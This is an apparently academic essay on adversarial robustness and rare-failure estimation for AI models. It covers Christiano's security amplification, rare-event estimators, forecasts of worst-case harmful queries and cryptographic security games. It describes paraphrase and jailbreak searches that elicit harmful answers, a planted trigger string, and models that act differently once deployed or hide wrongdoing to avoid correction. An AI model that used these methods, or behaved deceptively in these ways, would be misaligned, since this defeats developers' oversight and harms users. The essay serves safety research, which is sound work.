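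The condition guarantees very little against an attacker, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are harmless. Consider a photograph with 150,528 colour values that lies 0.25 from a flat boundary between two labels. A random change of length 1 is spread over all those dimensions, so it typically moves the image only about 0.0026 towards or away from the boundary. The chance that it crosses is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The classifier therefore meets the condition for any practical κ, but a white-box attacker can compute the direction of the boundary from the weights and cross it in a single step.

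### The worst distribution near D

Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the average over inputs but lets an opponent choose the distribution, within limits. Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train a model to minimise

> max E[loss(x)], for x drawn from P, over all distributions P with W(P, D) ≤ ρ

The loss measures how badly the model does on x. W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average of c(x′, x) over all the ways to turn D into P by moving probability from inputs x to inputs x′. Often c(x′, x) is the squared distance between x and x′. Because probability can move to any input, P may include inputs that D never produces.

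Even a small ρ can allow a failure rate far above the rate under D. Take the model M, which fails only on the string z, and let D be uniform over 128-bit strings, with distance measured in flipped bits. A random string differs from z in 64 positions on average, so changing only one input in a million to z moves inputs by an average of 0.000064 flips. At ρ = 0.000064, the worst failure rate is thus at least one in a million, although the rate under D is 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Unlike a perturbation budget, which limits how far each input can move, ρ limits only the average, so the opponent can move a few inputs a long way.

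Searching through all distributions near D directly would be hopeless. Sinha and colleagues use a duality theorem that replaces the search with a separate problem for each input:

> worst expected loss = min over γ ≥ 0 of (γρ + E[φγ(x)]), for x drawn from D
>
> φγ(x) = max over x′ of (loss(x′) − γ·c(x′, x))

The number γ sets the penalty for moving inputs. For each x, the opponent looks for the x′ with the greatest loss after subtracting this penalty. If the loss changes smoothly with the input and γ is large enough, the penalty term dominates the curvature of the loss. The function to maximise then has a single peak, which gradient steps find efficiently. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. The method also gives a computable upper bound on the worst expected loss for any ρ.

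A large penalty corresponds to a small ρ, so the efficient guarantee covers only small to moderate shifts. It also requires smooth activation functions, because finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard in general for networks with ReLUs. The upper bound is on average loss, so it can be low even when the model fails badly on a few inputs.

### Estimating rates too small to sample

If the failure probability p is one in a billion, a test of a million inputs will almost certainly find no failures, just as it would if p were zero. Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, studied whether other methods can do better with the same amount of computation. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions with independent tokens, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words. They counted an input as a failure if the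 model ranked a particular target token as the most likely to come next. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and chose 256 target tokens whose measured failure probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then estimated these probabilities using only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls.

One approach is importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs from a distribution Q that produces more failures than D, and corrects for this by giving each failure the weight D(x)/Q(x). If Q makes a failing input 10,000 times more likely than D does, each appearance counts as 1/10,000. The estimate is correct on average for any Q that can produce every failing input, but it is precise only if Q often produces the ones that contribute most to the failure rate. Wu and Hilton built one Q by raising the probability of individual tokens that made the target output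 more likely. They built another with a random walk through whole inputs, adapted from a known jailbreaking attack.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, runs ordinary inputs, records the network's internal activity just before the output, and extrapolates to values that would produce the target token, without searching for inputs that cause failures. In the better version, the tester splits each recorded activity vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n recordings into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 calls to the network yield about 4.3 billion. The method is valid only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

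Both importance-sampling methods beat activation extrapolation, and all the methods beat ordinary sampling, though the simplest form of extrapolation barely did. The loss function was undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to known probabilities. This adjustment helped the scores substantially, but a developer who needed the estimate would not have those probabilities.

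*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because its search had found no examples. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

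Parulekar and Liu added a method that approaches the failure in stages. It starts with a population of typical activity vectors and scores each by how close the target token is to coming first. Each stage discards the lowest scorers, which sets a new minimum score, then copies the remaining vectors and varies the copies at random while keeping their scores at or above that minimum. The estimated failure rate is the product of the fractions that passed each stage. If one in ten vectors passed each of eight stages, the estimate would be 10⁻⁸.

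When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method did best because its errors were mostly overestimates. The new method's errors also varied widely between targets, and some of its estimates were far too low. The reference values are also uncertain. At p = 10⁻⁹, 2³² samples contain only about four failures, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as diagnostic evidence and say it does not certify safety. Nobody has shown that these results hold for models of modern size or for realistic prompts.

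The Alignment Research Center has also tried to do without samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how a network's weights transform a whole distribution of inputs. They start from a Gaussian distribution and compute, layer by layer, the means and covariances of the network's activity, then higher-order quantities that measure how far it departs from a Gaussian. For networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and n units in each layer, their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε², once ε is small enough, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². They proved this for polynomial activation functions and ran their experiments with ReLUs.

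The advantage was greatest for rare events. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output unit exceeded a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/5,695. The new algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, down to about two in a million. It outperformed the other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

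These networks were untrained, so the result is limited evidence about deployed models. Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained networks, or networks whose weights an adversary has chosen, will require information about how the weights were produced. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. If the approach did extend to trained networks, developers could train a model directly to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that never occurred in training.

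### Forecasting the worst query

For deployed language models, researchers have focused on the probability that an individual query produces a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated this probability with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and reweighted the results to match the original model. Their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method requires access to the model's weights.

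In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how bad the worst query would be in a deployment much larger than the test. They estimated q(x) for each test query and converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q(x)). For many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above ψ is nearly linear in ψ when ψ is large. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

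On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln q for the worst query by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries has q = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has q = 10⁻⁴, that factor is two-thirds. The forecast for the worst query is then about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) among 10,000 queries and about 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%, or one failure in 60 tries) among 100,000. Forecasts like these can be made from a test in which no failures occurred.

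The main experiments covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, the figure was 72%. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, it predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time, and was correct in three cases out of four.

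These forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt. The largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Angell and colleagues later randomly split 7,725 reworded harmful requests, and estimates from 30% of them predicted the worst risks among the rest well. But rewordings of the same request could be on both sides of the split, so this was easier than forecasting risks for new kinds of request.

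### Rare failures can be easy to find

An attacker who draws inputs from D and can recognise a failure needs 1/p tries on average. A failure rate of one in 10,000 is therefore a serious weakness in any system that a script can query quickly. A better search than random sampling may need far fewer tries, so 1/p is only an upper bound on the difficulty of finding a failure.

Rewording a request is about the simplest way to search for a failure. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to defeat safety training. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst paraphrase. Getting a harmful answer by repeating the original would take about a million tries on average, compared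 with at most about 130 by cycling through the paraphrases. This was one of the larger differences, but shifts of several powers of ten were common, and ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

Some rare failures are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a given hash, but treating the function's output as random gives an easy estimate of that hash's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. Knowing a failure's probability is therefore not enough to tell how much computation a search for it would take. Likewise, M's failure rate is the same whether its weights contain z in plain form or only a hash of z, but a white-box attacker can read z from the weights only if it is in plain form.

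The hashed version of M also shows how an estimate can go wrong when somebody has planted the failure. An estimator that treated the hash as random would put the failure rate at 2⁻²⁵⁶, the chance that a given input matches the stored fingerprint. The true rate is 2¹²⁸ times higher, because whoever built M chose the fingerprint to match z. Information about how somebody chose the weights could therefore matter a great deal to methods that avoid searching.

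The failure rate p under D would have to be extremely low to rule out successful attacks. If a new distribution gives no input more than K times the weight it has under D, the failure rate under the new distribution is at most K·p. An attacker can put all the weight on one prompt, so when D is uniform over Carlini's 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, K is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ and the bound is useful only if p is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. A single failing prompt has that probability, so p would have to be zero, and the model would be worst-case robust over all those prompts.

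Wu and Hilton nevertheless see a use for such wide distributions. A model might behave well in training and badly when it detects signs of real deployment. To estimate the chance of a catastrophic action, a tester could choose a D that gives some probability, however small, to every input the model might receive in deployment. Catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model could never cause one by accident, or harmless flukes would dominate the estimate. A weaker requirement is a low failure rate under every distribution that someone can sample from with little computation, which makes the definition depend on how much computation the attacker can use.

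## Christiano's proposal to measure the difficulty of finding a bad input

In October 2016, Paul Christiano proposed that systems should behave acceptably, with high probability, on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. Every attacker's search is a way of sampling inputs, so this is close to computational robustness with an unspecified budget.

Christiano measured the security of a policy by the difficulty of finding an input on which it behaves badly, which roughly means failing to do even approximately what people want. A policy here is any procedure that picks a response to each input. He considered using the share of random inputs that are bad, but preferred difficulty because nobody will run into a bad input in practice if finding one takes exponentially long. A small share gives no such assurance, for example when the weights of the model M contain z in plain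 form.

### What each step has to achieve

The proposal is part of iterated amplification, a larger plan for training AI systems on human judgement. People respond badly to some inputs, such as threats, tricks or confusing arguments. A model trained to imitate people or get their approval inherits these weaknesses, and strong optimisation tends to find them.

Security amplification is the problem of using many copies of a policy A to build a slower policy, A⁺, that is much harder to attack. If A answers in a second, A⁺ might take a day. Engineers would then train a fast model to imitate A⁺, a step Christiano calls distillation, and amplify that model. The cycle would remove only weaknesses that came from people, so flaws introduced by the training itself would need a separate solution.

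The difficulty of an attack can be measured by the computation, queries, money or inside knowledge it requires. Hashing z in M's weights, for example, makes an attack much harder for a white-box attacker but no harder for a black-box one. Christiano therefore asked only that some notion of difficulty rise significantly. This is a weak requirement, because attackers will use whichever method is still easy.

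Each step also has to multiply the difficulty. Suppose the first system takes an hour to break. After twenty steps, the system would take 21 hours to break if each step added an hour, but about 120 years if each step doubled the time.

The first system must already be fairly secure, because A⁺ consists of many calls to A. If A failed on 1% of ordinary inputs, a computation with 1,000 calls would almost certainly include a failure. Christiano thought that people were secure enough to be the starting point, since other people cannot reliably exploit a careful person.

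People can also fail at random, whatever the input. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification aims to reduce this kind of failure. In his scheme, three copies each propose an action and then vote. If each copy goes wrong independently with probability ε, at least two go wrong with probability about 3ε², so a failure rate of 1% could fall to 0.03%.

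That is the best case for voting, because it assumes the sound copies can recognise each other's proposals as good. When engineers run a calculation three times, the correct runs agree, but sensible people may propose different sensible actions. If the faulty copy is much cleverer than the others, it may win them over. Voting also doesn't help with an input that makes every copy fail. For example, a clever argument that persuades Christiano to sabotage a project will also persuade ten copies of him. Security amplification is meant for inputs like that.

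### The magic phrase

Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, keeps any one copy of A from reading the whole input. The system stores information as messages, which are short texts with pointers to other messages or to copies of A. Each copy sees only a few messages at a time. It can follow a pointer, start another copy, send a copy a question, or reply to a question it received. The first copy receives a question about what to do, with a pointer in place of the input.

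Suppose A fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. The defence has to work without anyone discovering the phrase, because the attacker may be smarter than the defenders. If an attacker sends a message containing it, meta-execution could proceed as follows:

1. A copy receives a pointer to a list of characters and has other copies split the list into words.
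2. A different copy reads each word and answers questions about it, so one has seen "not", another "playing" and another "solitaire".
3. Other copies use pointers to represent the meaning: [x] has property [y], where [y] means lacking property [z], and [z] means currently performing action [w].

The system can now work with the meaning of the sentence, although no copy has read the phrase.

In a harder version of the example, A fails if it even thinks of the phrase, so a copy that had seen "not playing so" might fail by guessing the rest. Christiano suggests that copies vary their behaviour at random, which would make it hard to force them to produce any particular unusual phrase. The attacker would have to create a situation in which the copies would probably produce it despite this randomness. Reliability amplification could deal with occasional accidents. If the phrase were as common as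 "one more", these measures would not help, and A would not have been secure enough to start with.

The example makes it plausible that attacks become harder, but it doesn't show by what factor. Christiano called his reasoning vague and intuitive, and expected that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it improved security. He suggested an experiment in which people play the copies, and experimenters check whether these people can make decisions without ever encountering some simple idea, even when an adversary chooses the inputs.

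### Arguments that survive every inspection

Splitting up words doesn't protect against an argument that persuades people when it shouldn't, because somebody has to evaluate the argument eventually. Christiano hoped that copies could evaluate the argument's structure by checking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] while looking inside those messages as little as possible.

If the argument still persuades them, a single step may contain a smaller misleading argument, which another round of amplification could break down, or the sequence of steps may itself be misleading. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces A, and that still convinces A when A examines an abstract account of its own evaluation, then an account of that evaluation, and so on.

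Such an argument would be a fixed point of the process. Attacking the system would never be harder than finding this argument, no matter how many rounds anyone ran, so the difficulty would stop multiplying. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example. He also doubted that an argument which survived so much scrutiny should count as unreasonably convincing.

That doubt is about the specification. The argument belongs in the failure set if the set contains every input that leads A to a harmful false conclusion, but not if it contains only inputs that persuade A for reasons A would reject on reflection. The second definition removes the obstacle only by not counting the argument as a failure, and the conclusion could still harm people.

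### Why safe parts are not enough

Christiano later added a note to the proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. He gave no reason there. The closest thing to an explanation is in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, the 2018 contest in which he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. He mentioned that he had lowered his goals for security amplification because of an earlier comment, although he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

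Eric Langlois won a $3,000 prize for an objection to meta-execution. He pointed out that the framework appears to be Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can. For example, one pointer could hold the contents of a machine's memory and another the machine's current position in it. An attacker's input could then act as a program, which the copies could run together without any of them seeing anything harmful. Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, in which hackers who cannot add their own code to a system chain together pieces of the code already there.

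William Saunders added that a system in which each copy sees very little may be worse at noticing malicious inputs. Limiting what each copy sees could therefore make the copies safer but the whole system less safe.

The objection shows that protecting each copy is not enough to protect the system, but it does not prove that meta-execution fails. Langlois acknowledged that a framework that can run any program need not produce systems that run whatever program a stranger supplies, but suspected that any system useful for general questions would do so.

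### A measure of complexity

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tries to turn the examples into a general argument. He assigns each query a complexity, k. The simplest attack on one person has complexity kᴬ, and k⁰ is the complexity at which queries become too simple to break down further. Suppose kᴬ is greater than k⁰, and every query above k⁰ breaks into simpler pieces. Then a query just complex enough to attack one person reaches the members of a group only as pieces simpler than kᴬ, which are safe. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than kᴬ, and an attack on a group of groups more complex still.

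To define complexity, Christiano imagines drawing queries at random with a mixture of harmless methods. If µ(Q) is the probability of drawing Q, then

> k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, it takes 2ᵏ draws on average to get Q. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the average number of draws, so a step that adds a fixed number of bits to the simplest attack multiplies the difficulty by a fixed factor.

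Half the time, the random process first draws a query and then picks one of the N subqueries that arise in answering it. The same subquery can come from many queries. For example, "when did [a] happen?" could help to answer whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on all lead to the subquery Q′, then

> µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

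Q′ is therefore simpler than Q₁ if Q₁ contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum. When N is 16, the limit is 1/32, so each subquery has to leave out about five bits of information about the original query. An attacker would look for queries so distinctive that their subqueries revealed them. Christiano did not rule out such queries, and he was sure that a better definition of complexity was possible.

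He also considered testing whether simple queries are safe. He estimated that ten people could generate about two million queries a year, and that a little deliberate searching might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random draws. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits).

If 10⁸ random draws contained no attack, the total probability of attacks under µ would be at most 3 × 10⁻⁸, with 95% confidence. Every query more probable than that, meaning simpler than about 25 bits, would then be safe. Even a cleverer attacker could not find an attack among them, provided the testers recognise attacks when they see them. But there can be at most about 33 million queries that simple, so almost everything people want to ask would have to be broken down into simpler ones.

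### Abilities that cannot be broken down

Some abilities are lost when a task is broken into parts. The cryptographer Wei Dai gave the example of a translator who has learned French from examples and can use that knowledge only by reading whole sentences. Christiano proposed breaking the task down anyway and accepting worse translations. After enough rounds of this, the system might know no French and have to consult a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. The plan works only if enough copies of this overseer, with outside sources of information, can still solve arbitrarily hard problems.

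Dai objected that being helpful may be like translating, because people use knowledge they cannot put into words to interpret a request, judge what someone would want and keep that person in control. An overseer that handled only small pieces would take requests too literally and fail to notice when they were ambiguous. It could try to learn these skills from people outside the system, but the same problem would return, because asking them about large pieces could expose them to manipulation and asking about small ones would miss much of what they know. Christiano awarded Dai half the prize money for this argument and the discussion around it.

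Christiano replied by narrowing what counts as a failure. Dai had described an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks a bank, without knowing that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. His guarantee was meant to cover systems that work against their users, for example by hiding the theft to avoid correction. This narrower definition makes the guarantee easier to defend, but the guarantee would not rule out the bank hack Dai described.

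### The exchange over smarter attackers

Christiano and Wei Dai had already disagreed about attackers in 2016. In *control and security*, Dai hoped that controlling AI would not literally require robustness to adversarial inputs. Christiano said he would be satisfied with safety against attackers no smarter than the best AI that could be built with the available computation. He argued that a sufficiently powerful attacker could always break into the building, but that ordinary security flaws are troubling because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

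Dai knew of two ways to secure a system. The first is to prove that it is secure, but it seemed very hard to define "not smarter than the best AI" formally or use it in a proof. The second is to find and fix flaws before an attacker does, which Dai thought hopeless if the attacker is even slightly smarter than the defenders.

Christiano saw adversarial training as the only serious candidate, perhaps with red teams, groups that search for failures on the defender's behalf. Dai replied that another AI built with the same computation might have different abilities and find flaws the red team had missed. Because human judges train the red team to recognise catastrophes, it would also miss any that the judges could not recognise. Christiano answered that he had no solution yet but hoped to amplify robustness step by step. He admitted that his approach did not use the assumption that the attacker's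 power was limited.

Dai is right that "smart" is too vague for a proof, but a proof need not mention intelligence. Cryptographers set a limit on computation and cover every program within it, including the best AI that runs within that limit. The formal version of Christiano's definition can do the same. This answers the objection about definitions, but the much harder task of proving anything about a large learned model remains.

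Dai's case is stronger on red teams. A red team's failure to find a flaw is little evidence about attackers with abilities the team lacked, and there may be failures that no tester can generate. But defenders can sometimes protect against a flaw without finding it. A signature scheme would accept some forged signatures, for example, but it protects against them by making them infeasible to find. Meta-execution was an attempt to do something similar for human judgement, but Christiano never showed that it succeeded. He made a reasonable case for limiting the attacker, but the limit alone does not provide a method of defence.

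### Does alignment need adversarial robustness?

Researchers also disagree about whether an AI system with good aims needs to withstand any attacks other than those by hostile users. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) argues that it does, because AI research aims to build optimisers more powerful than any that exist now. Unlike a badly designed bridge, a badly designed AI might look for its own weaknesses and hide them. Developers can patch an accidental fault after it appears, but a capable adversary may already have acted by then. Partial monitoring may not help much either, just as watching one prison office does not stop prisoners from digging a tunnel from another.

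A commenter on the post proposes avoiding powerful adversarial optimisation. Developers would still need very low failure rates, because a random failure could create an adversary that is hard to remove. At the start, however, nothing would be searching for flaws in their safeguards. The commenter assumes that AI improves gradually, and would be much less optimistic if progress came in a sudden jump.

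A more specific version of the dispute concerns an agent that searches for the plan its learned value function scores highest. If that function gives some terrible plans very high scores, the search will tend to find them, even though nobody intended an attack. The opposing argument is that a capable agent also chooses how to plan. An agent that wants diamonds has reason to study geology, but no obvious reason to look for objects that its value function would wrongly score as diamonds. Yet in an unfamiliar environment, making such a fake might look to the agent like an easier way to make diamonds.

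*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that a model helping to check a main system is less likely to be exploited if its output is not used in training, as with some interpretability tools. Iterated amplification might, in the best case, steer the optimisation away from adversarial inputs. *The Hammer and the Nuke*, an undated blog post, is stricter about which research helps. It counts methods that certify that a policy stays the same under a class of interventions, and excludes adversarial training tested only by experiment.

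If a system never searches for inputs that exploit an imperfect evaluator, it may be enough for the evaluator to fail very rarely in the situations the system meets. A system that does search for such inputs is itself the attacker, and it gets better at finding them whenever developers make it more capable. An evaluator that was hard for one version to fool could then be easy for the next.

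## A security game for attackers with limited computation

Christiano asked for acceptable behaviour on every distribution that is easy to sample, but did not specify what counts as easy or what the attacker may see. Cryptographers specify such details by describing an attack as a game between a challenger, who sets up the system, and an attacker, who tries to break it. In the game for digital signatures, the attacker may ask for signatures on messages of their choice and wins by producing a valid signature on any other message. Garg and colleagues defined such a game for classifiers.

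### Three moves and a rule for winning

Each round goes as follows:

1. The challenger draws training examples from a distribution D and trains a classifier h on them.
2. The challenger draws one more example, an input x with its correct label y, and sends both to the attacker.
3. The attacker sends inputs to h and reads the answers, draws more examples from D if they help, and finally submits an input x′.

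When the classifier suspects tampering, it may answer with a special symbol, ⋆, instead of a label. An attacker who submits x unchanged wins if h(x) ≠ y. An attacker who submits a different input has to meet all of these conditions:

> x′ differs from x in at most b positions
>
> h(x′) ≠ y
>
> h(x′) ≠ ⋆

Without the separate rule for unchanged inputs, a classifier could look better under attack than in ordinary use. Suppose it answers ⋆ on 3% of ordinary inputs and labels everything else correctly, whatever the attacker does. Its ordinary error is 3%, because ⋆ is never the correct label. If only the conditions for changed inputs applied, no attacker would win, and the measured risk would be zero. With the separate rule, the attacker can return x unchanged and win those 3% of rounds.

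The game compares the answer on x′ with the label of the original input, so a correct answer to "Is 8 prime?" can again count as a win for the attacker. Garg and colleagues note that the challenger can use the correct label of x′ instead. The choice makes no difference for images or speech if small changes never alter the correct label. When the choice does matter, they suggest letting the attacker look up correct labels too. They also allow a white-box version and other restrictions on the attacker, such as access to only one part of an image.

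### Risk against attackers of size s

To limit the attacker's computation, Garg and colleagues treat the attacker as a circuit, a network of logic gates that handles inputs of one fixed length, and count its gates. Computational risk is the best chance of winning that any circuit of the permitted size can achieve:

> Risk(b, s) = max Pr[A wins], over all attackers A with perturbation budget b and at most s gates

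With no limit on s, this is the adversarial risk. Because an attacker can always hand back x,

> ordinary error ≤ Risk(b, s) ≤ adversarial risk

provided s is large enough to copy the input. Limiting computation helps the defender only if Risk(b, s) is well below the adversarial risk. For example, a classifier might get 2% of ordinary inputs wrong and have an adversarial risk of 90%, but lose only 2% of rounds to any attacker with a feasible amount of computation.

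Let n measure the length of the inputs. A learning method is computationally robust with risk at most R if, for every polynomial s(n), there is a negligible function negl such that

> Risk(b(n), s(n)) ≤ R(n) + negl(n)

A function is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c. The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. The extra term allows for lucky guesses, because an attacker can guess a secret n-bit key in one try with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Even a polynomial number of guesses succeeds with only negligible probability.

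### Attackers as distributions

Many attackers don't start from anybody else's input. If the attacker receives no x and may submit anything, these two statements about a system are equivalent:

> every attacker of size s finds a failure with probability at most ε
>
> the failure rate is at most ε under every distribution that a circuit of size s can sample

To see why, take any attacker A. Its output depends on random bits, so it has a distribution, and A wins exactly when its output is in F. A's chance of winning is therefore the failure rate under that distribution. Conversely, any circuit that samples a distribution is an attacker, because it can submit what it samples. Both statements therefore cover the same circuits and the same probabilities. This requires the sampling circuit to have the same access to the model as the attacker. If training is random, both probabilities are averages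 over the models that training might produce.

The equivalence gives Christiano's wording an exact meaning. Measuring the failure rate under ordinary use checks only one distribution of inputs. Gradient search, a paraphrasing program and a red-teaming model that runs for a week each produce a different distribution, and the bound ε must hold for every distribution that can be produced within the computational limit s.

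When there is a starting input, the attacker uses limited computation to turn D into a new distribution, moving each input at most b positions. The opponent in Sinha and colleagues' method has neither restriction.

Complexity theory has a similar standard. In *Easiness assumptions and hardness tests*, Kabanets allowed simulations of randomised algorithms to make mistakes, as long as the mistakes were computationally hard to find. One theorem guarantees that a simulation will appear correct to every efficient adversary, but only for infinitely many input lengths, which may not include a particular length of interest.

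### Detection in place of a perturbation budget

A limit of b changed positions makes little sense when the attacker writes the whole prompt. Later games drop the limit and let the defender look for suspicious inputs instead. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), the defender trains a classifier with error at most ε and gives it to the attacker, who replies with a batch of inputs. The defender must not raise an alarm if the batch comes from D. Against every attacker within the size limit, the defender must either raise the alarm or misclassify at most a fraction 7ε of the batch. If ε is 1%, the attacker wins by causing errors on more than 7% of the batch without setting off the alarm.

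*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives a newer version of the game, in which the defender publishes the model and a rule for flagging inputs but keeps private a string that the rule uses. The rule may flag some natural inputs, and it counts as detecting an attack if it flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate. This definition suits chatbots better than a count of changed characters, but it protects only against attackers who need to blend in. A single harmful answer in a batch of a thousand might cause a disaster while barely changing the error rate or the flag rate.

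The order in which players commit to a strategy also matters. Gluch and colleagues define a transferable attack as one procedure that beats every defender within a size limit. If no such attack exists, each attacker loses to some defender, but not necessarily the same one. A developer who has to publish one model needs a stronger guarantee, because that model must withstand every attacker.

### Asymptotic and concrete claims

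The definition with a negligible term is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as n grows but sets no limit at any particular n. An attack that takes n²⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but at n = 128 that is 2¹⁴⁰ steps, enough to try all 2¹²⁸ inputs to the model M. Garg and colleagues point out that when n is small, large polynomials make bounded attackers almost as strong as unlimited ones, and the negligible term covers the difference.

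A concrete claim specifies the attacker's running time t, the instance size n and a bound ε on the probability of success. Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* uses this form, in which no attacker with running time t succeeds on instances of size n with probability above ε. If nobody finds a shortcut, an attacker with time to compute 2⁸⁰ hashes would succeed with probability about 2⁻⁴⁸ against the version of M that stores only a hash of z.

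*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) gives an example of how cryptographers justify such numbers. The claim is that an attacker with 2¹⁰⁰ bit operations and 2⁵⁰ message blocks cannot break CBC-MAC, a method of authenticating messages that uses the cipher AES, with probability above 2⁻²⁰. The justification combines a theorem that breaking the method is hardly easier than breaking AES with a conjecture that an attacker with the same resources breaks AES with probability at most 2⁻²¹. People believe the conjecture because specialists have studied AES extensively. Cryptographers make the conjecture about AES rather than the whole method because specialists can study one cipher intensively, but not the hundreds of methods built on it.

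An ordinary trained network has no well-studied component of this kind. A concrete claim about its robustness is a conjecture about that one network, and few people may have tried to refute it before its developers replace the network. Garg and colleagues consider the asymptotic and concrete forms equally valid. The concrete form is more useful for a deployed model, because the model has one size and its attackers have specific amounts of computation.

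### How to refute a claim of robustness

Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who justifies her signature scheme with an assumption hardly weaker than "this signature scheme is secure". To avoid such circular arguments, Naor ranks assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false. The best ones allow a public challenge. For the assumption that factoring is hard, the solver submits two primes, which anyone can check quickly by multiplying them. An attack that breaks the assumption may succeed only rarely, but anyone who has such an attack must be able to win the challenge almost every time, so Naor lets the solver choose among many numbers to factor.

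Other assumptions are harder to test. Some can be checked only by running the attacker's program, and for others even that may not be enough. An example of the second kind is the assumption that if a program produces a certain kind of pair of numbers, the secret exponent linking them can be extracted from the program. Seeing the program produce pairs does not show whether anyone could extract the exponent.

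Garg and colleagues' definition is falsifiable in Naor's sense if training takes polynomial time and the challenger can efficiently draw labelled examples, for instance by choosing a label and generating an input to match. The challenger can then play the game, and an attacker refutes the claim by winning noticeably more often than R allows. If R is 1% and an attacker wins 2% of the time, 10,000 rounds should give about 200 wins instead of 100. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 20 or 30.

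Polynomial time can still mean a huge amount of computation. Each round begins with a new training run, so nobody could play 10,000 rounds with a large language model. The challenger also has to know who won. That is easy when the rule compares the answer with a known label, but much harder when the specification is that a chatbot must not help to build a bomb. If another model does the judging, an attacker might win rounds by fooling the judge.

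To refute computational robustness, an attacker has to keep winning new rounds within the budget. One failing input is not enough, because whoever found it may have exceeded the budget, been lucky, or learned it from an insider.

### When the model is fixed

A deployed chatbot is already trained, so the first move of the game is over. If the chatbot has a failing prompt, a program that prints that prompt wins every time, just as a program that prints z does against M. Storing one of Carlini's 1,000-token prompts takes only about two kilobytes, so the chatbot is not computationally robust at any realistic budget.

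Random choices don't help the attacker when the model is fixed and there is no starting input. If an attacker finds a failure with any probability above zero, at least one setting of its random bits leads to a failure. A circuit with those bits built in is no larger and always wins, so the highest chance of winning is either 0 or 1. Once the budget is large enough to output any input, computational robustness is the same as worst-case robustness.

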